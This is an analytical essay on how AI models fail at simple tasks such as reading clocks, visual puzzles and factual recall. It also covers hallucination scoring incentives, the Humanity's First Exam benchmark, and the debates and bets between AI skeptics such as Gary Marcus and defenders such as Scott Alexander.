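Models made this mistake in *Evidence of Cognitive Deficits and Developmental Advances in Generative AI* (2024), which showed them a clock at 5:45. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro 1.5 answered 9:00 because they took the long hand for the hour hand and ignored the short one. GPT-4o answered 9:30, as a person would after swapping the hands. A careful reader would rule out 9:30 because the hour hand would then be midway between the 9 and the 10, and the hand that GPT-4o took for the hour hand pointed straight at the 9.

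Photographs of clocks on the web tend to show the same few times, especially 10:10, so a model trained on them can learn that clocks usually show 10:10 without learning to read them. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that many models often gave this answer whatever the clock showed. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large open model, answered 10:10 for 73 percent of photographs of real clocks and 51 percent of computer-generated ones, although very few of the clocks showed that time. Models make a similar mistake when they give the famous solution to an altered riddle, but here the language model may never have received clear enough information from the image to overcome the habit.

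Researchers in China and Spain found that models failed mostly when the clock face or hands had an unusual design. They questioned whether the models had learned to read clocks or had only learned the examples. Safar's test was hard for the same reason. He drew 180 new clocks in 36 designs, mixing Roman and Arabic numerals and rotating some of the faces, and asked 720 questions about them.

Scores have since risen quickly. A later leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, ranks Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL 235B Instruct first with 39.4 percent and GPT-5 Chat second with 32.8 percent. It includes Gemini 3 Pro, so it must date from November 2025 or later. In April 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, used ClockBench as an example of uneven progress. *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that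 the best model by then, GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting, scored 50.6 percent, compared with 90.1 percent for people. Claude Opus 4.6 came last.

The best score rose from 13 to 51 percent in about seven months. The human score also moved slightly between these reports, so the test or its scoring may have changed, but not enough to explain such a large gain.

Long reasoning didn't reliably help. On the leaderboard, Qwen 3-VL scored 14.4 percent with thinking and 39.4 percent without it, and GPT-5 at high effort scored 11.1 percent, a third of GPT-5 Chat's score. More reasoning can't recover an angle that the model misread at the start, although that alone doesn't explain why the thinking models did worse. But GPT-5.4 took the lead with long reasoning turned on.

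There is less evidence on the newest models. In *State Beyond Appearance* (2026), a study from April, Gemini 3.1 Pro came within five minutes of the right time on 41 percent of clocks in one set of results and 25 percent in another. By the autumn, some researchers were using frontier models to judge clocks drawn by image generators. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 as judges, together with a specialized clock-reading program. *It's Always 10:10* (2026), which studies the generators' preference for that time, classified each drawing by where its blind readers had placed the two hands, not by the time they reported. This avoids mistakes in combining the hands' positions into a time, one of the steps that models got wrong in 2024.

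### Seeing a grid and seeing a scene

Scores on other simple visual tasks depend heavily on the model and its settings. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (July 2026) tested whether chatbots from four companies could tell which way the symbols on an eye chart faced.

| Chatbot | Fast mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 97.0% | 93.3% |
| Claude | 76.3% | 78.9% |
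| Grok | 64.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemini | 43.0% | 64.4% |

Thinking raised Grok's score by 32.5 points but lowered GPT's by 3.7. The prompt mattered even more. When the researchers sent the charts to Claude through its programming interface, it scored 98.6 percent with a full prompt and 50.1 percent with a shorter one. Depending on the prompt, someone could have cited Claude as nearly perfect at this task or as wrong about half the time.

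The strongest models now seem to see clean, regular pictures well enough. *Lost in the Grid* (November 2026) tested models on pushing boxes around a grid, much as in the computer game Sokoban. GPT-6.1 solved 61.8 percent of levels from a picture of the board, and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 82.2 percent. Replacing the picture with a text version changed these scores by less than five points. With either format, both models failed more often as the number of boxes grew. GPT-6.1, working from pictures, solved 78.7 percent of levels with one box and 45.3 percent of levels with three. Its remaining errors were thus mainly in planning, like those on long puzzles.

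The five open models in the study solved at most 1.3 percent of levels from a picture in a single answer. One, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, pushed no boxes in 38 percent of levels when given a picture. With text, its most common error was pushing a box to where it could no longer reach its goal. So the model often couldn't find the boxes in a picture, but it could find them in text and then planned badly.

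Pictures of three-dimensional scenes are much harder. *TuringSpace* (2026), also from November, tests models on spatial versions of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts, or 26 percent, and Gemini 4 Argon failed 153, or 41 percent. Across the models, 57.1 percent of failures came from misreading the screen, most often misjudging how far away something was. Only 7.4 percent came from clicking or dragging incorrectly.

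Some of the tasks show a new picture after every action so that a model can check its work. Misreading still caused 85 of the 129 failures on these tasks, because the models also misread the results of their own moves. It also caused 35 of the 63 failures on tasks that the researchers had designed to test reasoning, in which the model had to imagine rotating, folding or cutting an object.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (October 2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models on 522 visual tasks. It attributed 53 percent to misperceiving something visible, 41 percent to wrong guesses about what the picture didn't show, such as objects hidden behind an obstacle, and 5 percent to errors of logic. When at least five models failed the same task, typically 80 percent of them failed for the same reason. This suggests that the weakness comes from something the models share, which could be similar encoders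 or similar training pictures. These labels also depend on judgment, because a wrong answer doesn't always show whether the model misperceived the picture or reasoned badly.

Defenders of current methods can fairly blame these errors on perception rather than reasoning, as they can with miscounted letters, but that doesn't help a user who needs a gauge read correctly. The Spanish and Chinese team is concerned that similar small failures could have serious consequences in medical imaging or self-driving cars (IEEE Spectrum, 2025).

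### Invented facts

In *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?*, two models had to read an electric meter that showed 20 amperes. GPT-5 worked through the picture and answered 26. GPT-5-Mini was plainly unsure and guessed 20, which would get full marks on a test that counts only right answers.

Models also guess about facts and often present the guesses as knowledge, which researchers call hallucination. The best-known account of why this happens is *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and two colleagues published in September 2025. Three of the four worked at OpenAI. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

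Kalai and his colleagues first argue that a model pretrained on error-free text will still make errors, because some facts follow no pattern. A model can learn the regularities of spelling from many examples, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. They compare writing true statements with labeling given statements true or false. A model that wrote only true statements would give every false statement a very low probability, so it could also do the labeling. Writing true statements is therefore at least as hard as labeling them. They prove that, apart from small correction terms, a model's rate of false statements is at least twice its error rate on the labeling.

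For facts without a pattern, "Why Language Models Hallucinate" estimates the minimum error rate from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. This relies on an old statistical result that the share of observations seen only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

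The second half explains why later training doesn't remove these errors. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know," so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Even a random guess at someone's birthday is right about once in 365 tries. Developers who tune a model for high scores on such tests will end up with one that always guesses.

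Their remedy is to tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t at 75 percent, a wrong answer costs three points, so guessing pays only when the model is right more than three times out of four. Kalai and his colleagues want the standard benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a separate test of hallucination would have little effect while the most prominent leaderboards still rewarded guesses.

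SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, counts refusals separately from errors. The table gives OpenAI's published results for models answering without web search.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% |
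| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 62.5% | 37.1% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini (August 2025) | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The last two rows are the clearest example. By the usual scoring, o4-mini is slightly better than the newer GPT-5 thinking mini. But it answered three in four questions wrong, compared with one in four for the newer model. If each wrong answer lost a point, o4-mini would score −51 and GPT-5 thinking mini −4. GPT-4.5 would score about 25, because it answered far more questions correctly.

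Most of the improvement from o4-mini to GPT-5 thinking mini came from declining to answer. When GPT-5 thinking mini answered, it was wrong 54 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for o4-mini. OpenAI chose most of the questions because GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 had got them wrong, so the error rates are much higher than users would see in ordinary conversation.

The comparison fits Kalai's account but can't confirm it, since OpenAI changed many things between the two models. The remedy would work only if a model can estimate how likely its answer is to be right. GPT-5 thinking mini evidently could to some extent, because its accuracy on the questions it answered was nearly twice o4-mini's.

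The argument partly supports skeptics who regard invented facts as a built-in defect, because it implies that a model will make such errors after pretraining even if its training text is perfect. But it also implies that the errors are avoidable afterwards, since a model that answers "I don't know" makes none, though it is also less useful.

The figures in the table end in August 2025, so they don't show how often 2026 models invent facts. In the spring of 2026, models were still writing proofs of false statements, which is a related weakness. Web search can supply facts a model hasn't memorized, so a user with search turned on should expect a lower error rate than one measured without tools.

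### Humanity's First Exam

On November 24, 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, which tests whether models can answer easy questions correctly every time. The name is a reply to Humanity's Last Exam, an earlier test of expert knowledge. Kelly and colleagues collected elementary errors that people had shared widely on social media, such as miscounts and answers that accepted a false premise. They sorted these errors into 23 abilities and wrote new questions for each. One question in the public set shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture are not steaming.

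The finished test has 544 questions covering 20 of the abilities. They form 136 families, each with an original question, called the seed, and three variants. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. The 18 models answered without web search or code.

The main measure, "family pass⁴", gives credit for a family only if the model answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, so it combines pass^k with a test of variants. Each model answered every question six times. If Kelly and colleagues used the standard way of estimating pass⁴ from more than four attempts, one wrong answer in 24 cuts the credit for a family to a third, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four attempts at that question are all correct.

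The top five models averaged 85.8 percent on this measure, against 96 to 98 percent on single answers. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was best on both, with 92.4 percent of families and 97.8 percent of single answers. Google's own flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, got 80.5 percent of families, Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7 percent, and the weakest model got 18.6 percent. The top five could solve every family at least once and the weaker models could solve nearly every one, so almost all of the difference between the two groups comes from consistency.

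If Astra's errors had been spread evenly, its chance of getting 16 answers in a row right would have been 0.978¹⁶, or about 70 percent. It actually scored 92.4 percent, which means its errors were concentrated in about ten of the 136 families. A user who never asked questions from those families might find Astra almost perfectly reliable, while one who often did would see it fail repeatedly.

Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of all wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the two largest groups were misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31 percent of all errors) and miscounting objects (23 percent). This is partly because 316 of the 544 questions, or 58 percent, include a picture. But those questions produced at least 73 percent of the errors, so models got them wrong at least 1.9 times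 as often as the text questions. Longer reasoning helped far less with visual questions than with text and symbols, as was the case with clocks.

These figures don't measure how often models fail easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues chose only seed questions that a model had failed. In May and June 2026, they put each candidate question four times to five models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. They kept a question only if at least one model got it wrong at least once and the failure looked absurd in such a capable model. The test therefore leaves out questions that all five models always got right, which probably include most of the easy questions people ask.

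The filter was loose, though, because a question passed if any one of 20 attempts produced an error. A question that all five models had a 99 percent chance of getting right on each attempt would still have had an 18 percent chance of passing. At 97 percent, the chance would have been 46 percent. The test therefore mixes questions that models can't answer reliably with others that one small model happened to miss once.

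Kelly and colleagues also filtered questions in people's favor, keeping only seeds that at least three of four human raters answered correctly. Those raters averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt, compared with 96 to 98 percent for the top five models. The best models therefore did better on single answers, even though both filters should have made models look worse next to people. Nobody seems to have tested whether a person could give 16 right answers out of 16 across a family. People get bored and careless, but they may make fewer errors on the questions Astra gets wrong, so their score on the family measure is hard to guess.

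The filter also affects claims about progress. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that frontier models improved significantly on the test over the previous six months. That period began at about the time of the filtering, so part of the improvement may come only from retesting questions that the panel had answered wrong by chance. The panel also had two models each from Google and Anthropic but only one from OpenAI, so the test may cover slightly more of the Google and Anthropic models' weak points.

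Google keeps 432 of the questions private, which reduces the risk that developers will train on them. It is also running a competition until December 15 for everyday questions that current models still get wrong, and plans to update the test with them. If it does, scores may fall even though no model has become worse.

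## Do quick reversals undercut the skeptics?

Just as Google plans to refill its test with new failures, skeptics often look for a new example when a model passes an old one. Defenders of current methods complain that they then draw the old conclusion from it. The argument from reversal turns this complaint into a case against them:

1. A skeptic cites a failure as evidence that the current paradigm has a built-in limit.
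2. A later system of the same paradigm succeeds at the task.
3. The failure was therefore not evidence of such a limit.
4. This has happened many times, so the failures that skeptics cite now will probably go away too.

### Alexander and Marcus in 2022

The best-known version of this argument is Alexander's *My Bet*, a blog post from June 2022. It describes a cycle in which someone releases an impressive model, and someone else ("usually Gary Marcus") shows that it fails at trivial tasks and concludes that those tasks require true intelligence. A bigger model of the same kind then does the tasks easily, and the critics look for slightly harder ones.

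His evidence came partly from prompts that Marcus had published in January 2020. In one, someone put two trophies on a table and added another, and GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, gave a total of five. In another, it gave Creole as the fluent language of a person who grew up in Mykonos. Alexander gave nine of these failed prompts to the newest version of GPT-3, which answered three trophies and Greek. He counted five to seven right answers, depending on how strictly he graded. In one doubtful case, GPT-3 gave Spanish as the fluent language of a person from Trenton, New Jersey. Alexander thought this reasonable, because Americans rarely mention that they speak fluent English. When he made it clearer that he wanted the person's most likely first language, GPT-3 answered English.

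Alexander concluded that each of Marcus's examples "gets corrected within a year or two," but his own results support a weaker claim. The newer model passed between 63 and 77 percent of the examples about two years after Marcus published them, counting Alexander's retest of six GPT-3 prompts, on which he gave it four and a half out of six. Retrying only failures also tends to exaggerate improvement.

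Alexander was more careful about what the fixes proved. ELIZA, an early chatbot, would greet a user again if the user typed "Hello" in the middle of an hour-long conversation, and its makers could correct this without giving it any real intelligence. In the same way, he wrote, GPT models might still lack something that people have, but none of Marcus's examples had shown it.

Marcus accepted that any given example was now more likely to get a right answer, but he saw "zero qualitative change." He offered to bet that if OpenAI gave him and Davis unrestricted access to GPT-4, they would find many failures of physical, causal and other everyday reasoning within a day. Alexander declined because he also expected them to succeed, and disagreed only about what the failures would mean.

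Alexander then argued in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that a model's failures don't prove a permanent limit. GPT-2 had about one billion parameters and GPT-3 about 100 billion, and he used 100 trillion for the human brain, a figure he himself called irresponsible. On those numbers, a system 100,000 times smaller than the brain reasoned badly, and one 1,000 times smaller reasoned noticeably better. Alexander could not see how this showed that no such system would ever reason well. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 percent right to GPT-3's 63 percent, and nobody thinks a five-year-old has reached a permanent limit.

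This is a good objection to Marcus's early evidence. A failure points to a built-in limit only if a system without that limit would probably have passed, but a network that was merely too small would also have failed. The objection doesn't show that a larger network will succeed, and Alexander said he was close to 50-50 on whether scaling would be enough to produce real models of the world.

Marcus replied in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that researchers had already given scaling a good look, with a larger budget than almost any project in history. He also cited BIG-bench, a large set of tests for language models that 442 people had just published. They found that some abilities improved as models grew, but concluded that others would need new approaches.

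Alexander also gave a 40 percent chance that AGI would arrive without another paradigm shift, not counting any needed for a model to handle more than short text. He gave a 66 percent chance that it would descend from deep learning without people deliberately adding the symbolic systems that Marcus favors. Marcus accepted both bets, putting the chance that the field needs a paradigm shift at 90 percent and the chance that it needs symbols at 80 percent. He took Alexander's figure for symbols to be 34 percent, but that includes a 10 percent chance that AGI wouldn't descend from deep learning at all, so they were probably slightly further apart than Marcus thought. Neither bet can pay out until most people agree that AGI exists.

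### Five pictures

One bet from that summer does have a result. DALL-E 2, then OpenAI's image generator, was bad at compositionality, or combining parts in the right relations to each other. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox that wore lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected ordinary progress to fix this. A reader called Vitor replied that a fix would require an actual model of the world, and that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete," or as hard as building a general intelligence.

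They bet $100 on five prompts, including the fox, a llama with a bell on its tail and a raven with a key in its mouth. By June 1, 2025, a model had to get at least one of ten images per prompt exactly right for three of the five prompts. In September 2022, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had done it. Readers objected, and professional data labelers at Surge agreed with them, so he withdrew the claim. His later post *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* sets out the whole history.

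| Date | Image generator | Prompts passed | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5, later cut to 1 | Alexander, then Surge |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander; Gwern, the agreed judge, confirmed that he had won |

The terms were generous, because one good image out of ten was enough. A generator that drew each scene correctly one time in 15 would have had an even chance of winning. GPT-4o did far better than it had to and drew all five on the first try. A generator that succeeded half the time would have had about a 3 percent chance of doing that.

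Vitor conceded. He also complained that Alexander had adjusted the terms and announced victory twice without consulting him, and Alexander apologized in *Open Thread 390*. One adjustment was to let robots stand in for people, because Imagen refused to draw humans. That change didn't affect the final result.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won but disputed his claim that AI had mastered compositionality. Marcus asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. On the first try, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. Marcus also suspected contamination, because the five prompts had been public for three years.

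Alexander replied that GPT-4o also succeeded on new prompts of about the same difficulty, which makes contamination an unlikely explanation. But he had also reported that it failed a harder prompt, in which a fox with a raven on its shoulder held a basketball and read a newspaper. Both men's tests fit a model that had learned to combine three or four elements but made mistakes with more. This counts against Vitor's view that such scenes were as hard as general intelligence, though a three-year bet on five scenes couldn't show that the ability was general. The exchange doesn't include results for image generators from 2026.

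### What the skeptics claimed

Quick reversals count most against skeptics who said such systems would never do a particular thing. Marcus has often made weaker claims. In 2020 he called GPT-2's failures "a clear sign that it is time to consider investing in different approaches." GPT-3's improvements don't refute that advice about research. When Alexander described him as claiming proof that purely statistical AI was a dead end, Marcus answered that the failures were "evidence (not proof)."

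At other times Marcus has clearly claimed a permanent limit. In his first reply to Alexander, he called language models on their own "inherently weak at understanding the physical and psychological world." In 2023 he wrote that no amount of training data would teach them to multiply. After the image bet, he predicted that failures of compositionality would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 "because of limitations inherent in ..."

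The claim about multiplication concerns a specific task, so a model could refute it by doing that task. The claim about understanding is much harder to test, because it doesn't specify what a system with understanding could do that one without it couldn't. Alexander complained that Marcus couldn't name any kind of reasoning problem that GPT models would never solve. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson likewise asked Marcus for tasks that even a GPT-10 would do poorly on without new ideas.

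Marcus did answer, promising to post a video admitting he was wrong if a GPT-10 that was just a bigger GPT-3 could read whole novels, watch whole movies, answer subtle questions about the characters' motives and tell people when to laugh. The test is clear, but nobody can run it because no company has built that model, and the leading systems differ from GPT-3 in much more than size.

Some critics have openly said that a model proved them wrong. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, the psychologist Steven Pinker admitted that GPT-3 had refuted his intuitions about what a huge trained network could do. He still thought that GPT-3 had no way to represent intentions, and that this was why no one was using it to answer email or write articles or legal briefs. People now use chatbots for all of these. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that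 when OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it quoted Harvey, a company that sells legal AI, praising the model's drafting. Harvey is a business partner, but it would have been strange for a supplier to law firms to say this of GPT-3.

The computer scientist Donald Knuth had worked for several weeks on an open problem before Claude Opus 4.6 solved it. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days." Kambhampati's group revised its description of the models after testing o1.

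A claimed reversal can also be wrong. In June 2025, Marcus wrote that Claude could hardly ever solve the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs. Two people commented under his article that a chatbot had solved it for them. One had used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other had got a nine-disc solution with an animation, but said it worked at quiet times of day and not at busy ones. Neither gave a success rate, and both chatbots had produced code. In repeated trials, the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently failed at eight discs.

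### Are the newer systems the same paradigm?

Marcus's second defense is that the systems that overcame the old failures differ from the ones he criticized. Since GPT-3, developers have added long reasoning and tools.

Marcus argues in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) that his criticism of scaling has held up. His 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" attacked the idea that "scale is all you need," where scale meant more pretraining data and computing power. GPT-2 was a pure language model, but o3 can write a Python program and have an ordinary interpreter run it. Marcus quotes Chollet as saying that combining a language model with a code interpreter is obviously neurosymbolic. He also points to results xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4, which scored much higher on Humanity's Last Exam with tools than without. He adds that reasoning models borrow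 from symbolic AI when they try several solutions and combine the results.

His claim about pretraining alone is well supported. The largest jump on Blocksworld came with o1-preview, a reasoning model, so someone who claimed in 2022 that a larger GPT-3 would be enough can't cite o1 as proof.

But most skeptics made a broader claim, that networks that learn from data without built-in rules can't plan or produce proofs. A model is still that kind of network after reinforcement training, and nobody writes down how to stack blocks. Several of the biggest reversals also happened without any tools. Gemini won its olympiad gold medal that way, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the newly generated planning problems with random names. Calling o1 a new paradigm saves the claim about pretraining, but not the broader claim.

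Tools are a harder case. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus examined Claude Code's source code after it leaked in the spring of 2026. He found a central file of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, much of it a large set of if-then rules that would have been familiar to the founders of symbolic AI. He concluded that "The paradigm has changed" and that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

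Supporters of learning-based AI object to hybrid systems. Richard Sutton, who shared a Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, is known for the "bitter lesson" that general methods which exploit more computing power eventually beat methods into which researchers build their own knowledge. By that reasoning, hybrids may help for a while, but general methods will overtake them. According to Scientific American, Sutton told Nature that adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is "probably a mistake." The magazine also reports LeCun's view that neurosymbolic approaches are incompatible with the way neural networks learn.

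Brooker (2025), by contrast, denies any conflict between running code and Sutton's lesson. Sutton warned against building in what people have already discovered. A programming language contains no theory of how to solve the user's problem, so giving a model access to one adds computing power and still leaves the model to discover the solution.

Infobae's columnist, who builds such systems for companies, describes a change that supports Brooker. Until 2025, he and his colleagues wrote rules for each case and used the model for little more than drafting text or extracting data, because a model left alone for ten steps got lost. Now the model supplies the expertise, and the harness handles permissions, tools and memory but contains no subject knowledge. In the expert systems of the 1980s, specialists' knowledge was written into the rules. If the columnist's experience is typical, hand-written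 rules remain but no longer supply the expertise, as they did in symbolic AI.

Marcus's claim that scaling had nothing to do with it also goes too far. Claude Code had been available since early 2025, but in *November Inflection*, Fowler (2026) dates the big change in programming to November 2025, when Anthropic released the model Opus 4.5. He credits the model and the harness together. Anthropic was updating both, so their effects can't be separated by dates alone, but comparisons that hold one fixed show that each matters. Neon did much better on SWE-sweep in Google's own harness, and GPT-6 Astra far outscored GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 when both used the same harness.

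ARC Prize found that Astra kept compact notes on each game, recording the level, the position of moving parts and what each control did. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product explicitly builds and manipulates symbolic models of the world. He added that nobody knew yet how robust the ability was, or much about how the system worked.

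That evidence supports Marcus's view that symbols are useful for reasoning about unfamiliar situations. But Alexander's bet was about whether people would have to add symbolic systems deliberately, and as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, a trained network produced the notation itself. Marcus would have a better claim if OpenAI had trained Astra on symbolic notes written by engineers.

In 2022, Marcus said he would count it as a paradigm shift if the field stopped simply scaling and made language models one component of a larger architecture that could read and write symbolic statements in memory. Coding agents that keep notes in files come close to this, so he can fairly say that he predicted the general design of these products.

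If Marcus takes credit for today's agents as the hybrids he asked for, though, he can't also use their mistakes as evidence against pure language models. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he says that Claude Code still makes plenty of mistakes and that the neurosymbolic approach is "not a panacea," only a starting point. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, by Belle and Marcus, also describes persistent trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning in large models. Likewise, defenders of pure scaling can't claim successes that depended on a calculator or a search engine.

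### Will the remaining failures go the same way?

Even if everyone accepts the past reversals, they don't show that the present failures will disappear. The failures that remain are the ones developers have not yet managed to fix, so they are not a random sample of all those skeptics have cited.

Suppose that skeptics publish 100 failures, that 90 of them have an even chance of disappearing each year, and that the other ten are permanent. After four years about 84 will be gone, and ten of the remaining 16 will be permanent. The past rate of fixes, though accurate, would therefore be a badly wrong forecast for those 16. In practice skeptics keep publishing new failures, and the new ones are more likely to disappear than the old. How long a particular failure has lasted is therefore a better guide to its future than how many others have disappeared.

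Invented facts are among the oldest failures that skeptics cite. Marcus says he warned in 2001 that neural networks would make up facts if they had no database-like way to keep individuals apart from kinds, and called this "an inevitable downside." Models still make up facts, but the rate isn't fixed. It fell on SimpleQA once a model declined more questions. Models also still misread clocks, though they have become much better at reading them. Even GPT-6.2 Astra is still inconsistent on a small share of easy questions.

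All of these failures have shrunk, which is better evidence that they will keep shrinking than any list of other failures that went away, but weak evidence that they will disappear. Alexander's own forecasts allowed for failures that shrink without disappearing. In 2022 he gave a 66 percent chance that before 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and suggested beating a ten-year-old as a test. The best models already beat adult raters on single answers to Humanity's First Exam, so they would probably beat a ten-year-old. They still make embarrassing errors, and users keep sharing examples online.

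### Which claims have fallen

| Claim | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Image generators can't combine parts correctly without a new approach (Vitor, 2022) | Wrong for scenes as hard as those in the bet; harder scenes still failed in 2025 |
| Language models retrieve plans and can't plan (Kambhampati, 2024) | Overturned by reasoning models without tools |
| Existing training may not be enough for rigorous proofs (Petrov and colleagues, 2025) | Wrong for olympiad problems within a year |
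| No amount of data will teach a language model to multiply (Marcus, 2023) | Unsettled for 2026 models without a calculator |
| More pretraining alone won't cure reasoning errors and invented facts (Marcus, 2022) | Not refuted; developers added reasoning training and tools |
| Language models on their own are unreliable (Marcus, 2022) | Still true, but much less so than in 2022 |
| AGI will need symbolic components (Marcus, 2022) | Open |

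The skeptics' claims that were overturned each named a task, and most also gave a reason why models would keep failing at it, such as the idea that models only retrieve plans. The reversals undercut those reasons most of all. The claims that still hold are mostly about reliability or AGI as a whole. They have lasted partly because they are true and partly because they are harder to test.

Marcus has since made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which they wrote together, lists ten demanding tasks, and a panel of judges will decide how many of them AI systems can do by then. If the answer is eight or more, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Brundage's side is worth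 taking only for someone who thinks AI has at least a 91 percent chance of doing eight or more of the tasks.

In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. Marcus estimated that the model might meet one or two of the ten criteria in his bet with Brundage, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026). Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) quotes Marcus's complaint that Huang had given no evidence or definitions. Marcus is judging his own bet, and the panel may be more generous. But Astra would have to meet eight criteria for Brundage to win, six more than Marcus's higher estimate, and the bet has a little over a year left.

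## Do failures on new variants count for more?

When Kaj Sotala made his argument in April 2025, he expected developers to fix his examples and said in advance that the fixes wouldn't change his view. He therefore doesn't have to drop his argument when a model solves one of them, whereas someone who says that models will never solve a certain puzzle has to drop that claim when a model solves it.

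Sotala, in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, collected easy tasks that the leading models of the time got wrong. He argued as follows:

1. The models' other abilities would lead anyone to expect success on these tasks.
2. The models fail anyway, so what they learned in training doesn't carry over well to tasks they haven't practiced.
3. A general intelligence has to cope with new situations, so current methods probably won't produce one without further breakthroughs.
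4. Developers could easily train a model on everything in the list, so its success there would be "zero evidence" about its ability to reach AGI.

Sotala is certain that models could learn every task on his list, but he expects them to keep failing in puzzling ways at other important tasks that nobody has trained them on. He contrasts this view with predictions that models will never do a particular thing, such as Marcus's claim about multiplication.

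### The sliding puzzle

One task was a sliding puzzle with six named pieces on a 3-by-3 grid. The solver moves one piece at a time into an empty square beside, above or below it, and has to find the shortest solution.

| Row | Start | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Sun, Leaf, empty | Snake, Star, Flower |
| Middle | Bell, Snake, Star | empty, Sun, empty |
| Bottom | empty, Flower, empty | Leaf, empty, Bell |

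Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in thinking mode, checked its solution several times and still got it wrong. On its seventh move, it slid Snake left into the square occupied by Flower. Its diagram of the board then omitted Snake, and when Snake reappeared, Star was missing. When asked about the move, Claude acknowledged an error and replaced the move with another illegal one. DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 each moved a piece diagonally at least once. GPT-4.5 also gave the length of the shortest solution as 30 moves.

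The shortest solution takes 15 moves, which a solver can prove by adding up distances. Each move carries one piece one square, and Sun has to travel at least two squares, Leaf three, Bell three, Snake two, Star two and Flower three, for a total of 15.

Claude had failed to use a method it could describe. When Sotala began by asking how to solve such a puzzle in general, it described a suitable search algorithm. He then gave it the same puzzle, and it wrote the algorithm as a program, ran it and found the 15 moves. Models make a similar mistake when they guess at a letter count instead of spelling out the word.

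Sotala's other examples came mostly from ordinary use. Models asked several questions at once after he had told them to ask only one. In a story, a character left an item in a jacket pocket in a closet, and Claude later had her touch it in her pocket. Another user repeatedly beat o1 at tic-tac-toe with the same strategy in a single conversation. Sotala thinks models often apply a stock pattern without checking whether it fits the situation.

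Commenters soon retested the puzzle. OpenAI's o1 and o3 solved it by writing and running a search program. o4-mini gave the right number of moves on its first attempt the day OpenAI released it, and listed a valid solution when asked. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the right algorithm but didn't run it, and answered 23.

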